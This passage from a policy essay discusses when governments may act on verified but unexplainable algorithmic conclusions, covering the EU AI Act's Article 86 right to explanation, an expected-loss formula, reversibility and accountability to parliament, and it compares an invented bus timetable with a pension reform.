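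The right to an explanation under Article 86 has probably applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. In July 2026, the European Union postponed three sections of Chapter III, until 2 December 2027 for the kinds of system that Article 86 covers. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendments do not appear to change it. But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains. Until a court decides otherwise, a benefits office could argue that none of its systems counts as high-risk before December 2027, and that nobody can claim an explanation until then.

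Even when Article 86 clearly applies, a benefits office might comply by telling an applicant that the system gave her a high risk score because of gaps in her work history, and that an official then refused her claim. It would not have to explain why such gaps predict fraud. The article also covers only decisions about individuals, so it gives citizens no right to an explanation of a national speed limit or a pension law.

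### Deciding whether to act

These arguments and rulings suggest that a government with a verified conclusion it can't explain should first compare what was verified with what its decision depends on. If a proof covers only a model of the economy, the government still needs evidence that the model fits the real economy.

It should then ask how quickly it could undo the decision. If p is the probability that the conclusion is wrong, h the harm per month, and T the number of months before the government notices and reverses the decision, then

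expected loss = p × h × T

Even a very small p can be too large when T is several decades. The formula also leaves out harm that continues after the reversal, such as the loss of a hospital whose staff have moved away.

The sum of a decision's gains and losses does not show who bears the losses. A government has more freedom to act without an explanation if the people who might lose also stand to gain, or if it can compensate them. If the losses fall on people who had no say and can't avoid them, the government owes those people reasons that address their situation.

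Finally, people must still be able to reject the decision. Parliament needs the power to amend it, individuals need somewhere to appeal, and the government needs enough staff and data to return to the old method. Without these, the government should not act on the conclusion, even if it has passed every check. An emergency can justify an exception. For example, people may drown if they wait for someone to explain a flood forecast.

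The government may act without an explanation if the statement matches, the decision is easy to undo, the losses are small or compensated, and people can still reject the decision. If the decision is hard to undo or its losses fall on people who can't avoid them, officials should be able to explain why they prefer it to the alternatives, and parliament should vote on it. These thresholds are debatable, and someone persuaded by Lafont might demand reasons for much less serious decisions.

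### A bus timetable and a pension reform

Both cases in the table are invented. The city case uses the timetable from the earlier example. The pension system proposes a 300-term formula that sets each person's retirement age and payments.

| | Bus timetable | Pension reform |
|---|---|---|
| What passed the check | The city's 40 buses can run it, and no other timetable has a lower total journey time for last month's passengers | The fund never runs out of money in the official model |
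| What people care about | Getting to work, school and hospital on time | Whether the fund lasts in reality, and who pays for it |
| Time needed to undo it | A few weeks | Decades, and some losses are permanent |
| Who may lose | 300 people on the hill | People close to retirement |
| How they can reject it | Complain, or persuade the city to restore the old timetable | Persuade parliament to change the law |

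The city may try the timetable for three months, even though nobody can explain why a particular bus leaves at 7:52. If the new timetable has a 5% chance of being worse than the old one, and a worse timetable would cost 200,000 euros a month for two months, the expected loss is 20,000 euros. The city should first publish how it weighs long delays and ask the council to vote on that weight. It could also run a minibus for the people on the hill. A passenger who can no longer reach the hospital in time for her dialysis can contest the timetable by saying so, without knowing how the system produced it.

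The pension reform fails three parts of the procedure. The proof covers a model, and nobody knows how many children people will have in thirty years. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the formula underpays a million pensioners by 50 euros a month, and that nobody notices for 15 years. The expected loss is

0.05 × 50 million × 180 = 450 million euros

Some of those pensioners would die before the government could repay them, and a woman who had worked two unnecessary years could not get them back. She would also want to know why she must work until 68 when her colleague can retire at 66. Telling her that the formula keeps the fund solvent would not explain the difference, because many other formulas might also keep it solvent.

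Parliament could formally reject the reform, but its members might find the reform hard to amend. If they changed one of the 300 terms, the proof would no longer apply, and ministers could tell them to accept the formula unchanged or put the fund at risk. The government should therefore have the AI system test any proposed amendment and search for the best rule that officials can explain.

Members could then compare costs. Suppose the unexplained formula needs contributions of 19% of pay, and a simple rule that links everyone's retirement age to life expectancy needs 19.2%. Someone who earns 3,000 euros a month would pay 6 euros a month more under the simple rule, and many people would probably accept that for a pension they can understand. If the simple rule needed 25%, that person would pay 180 euros more, and members might reasonably prefer the formula. In that case, they should introduce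 the formula gradually, guarantee a minimum pension and keep the simple rule ready as a replacement.
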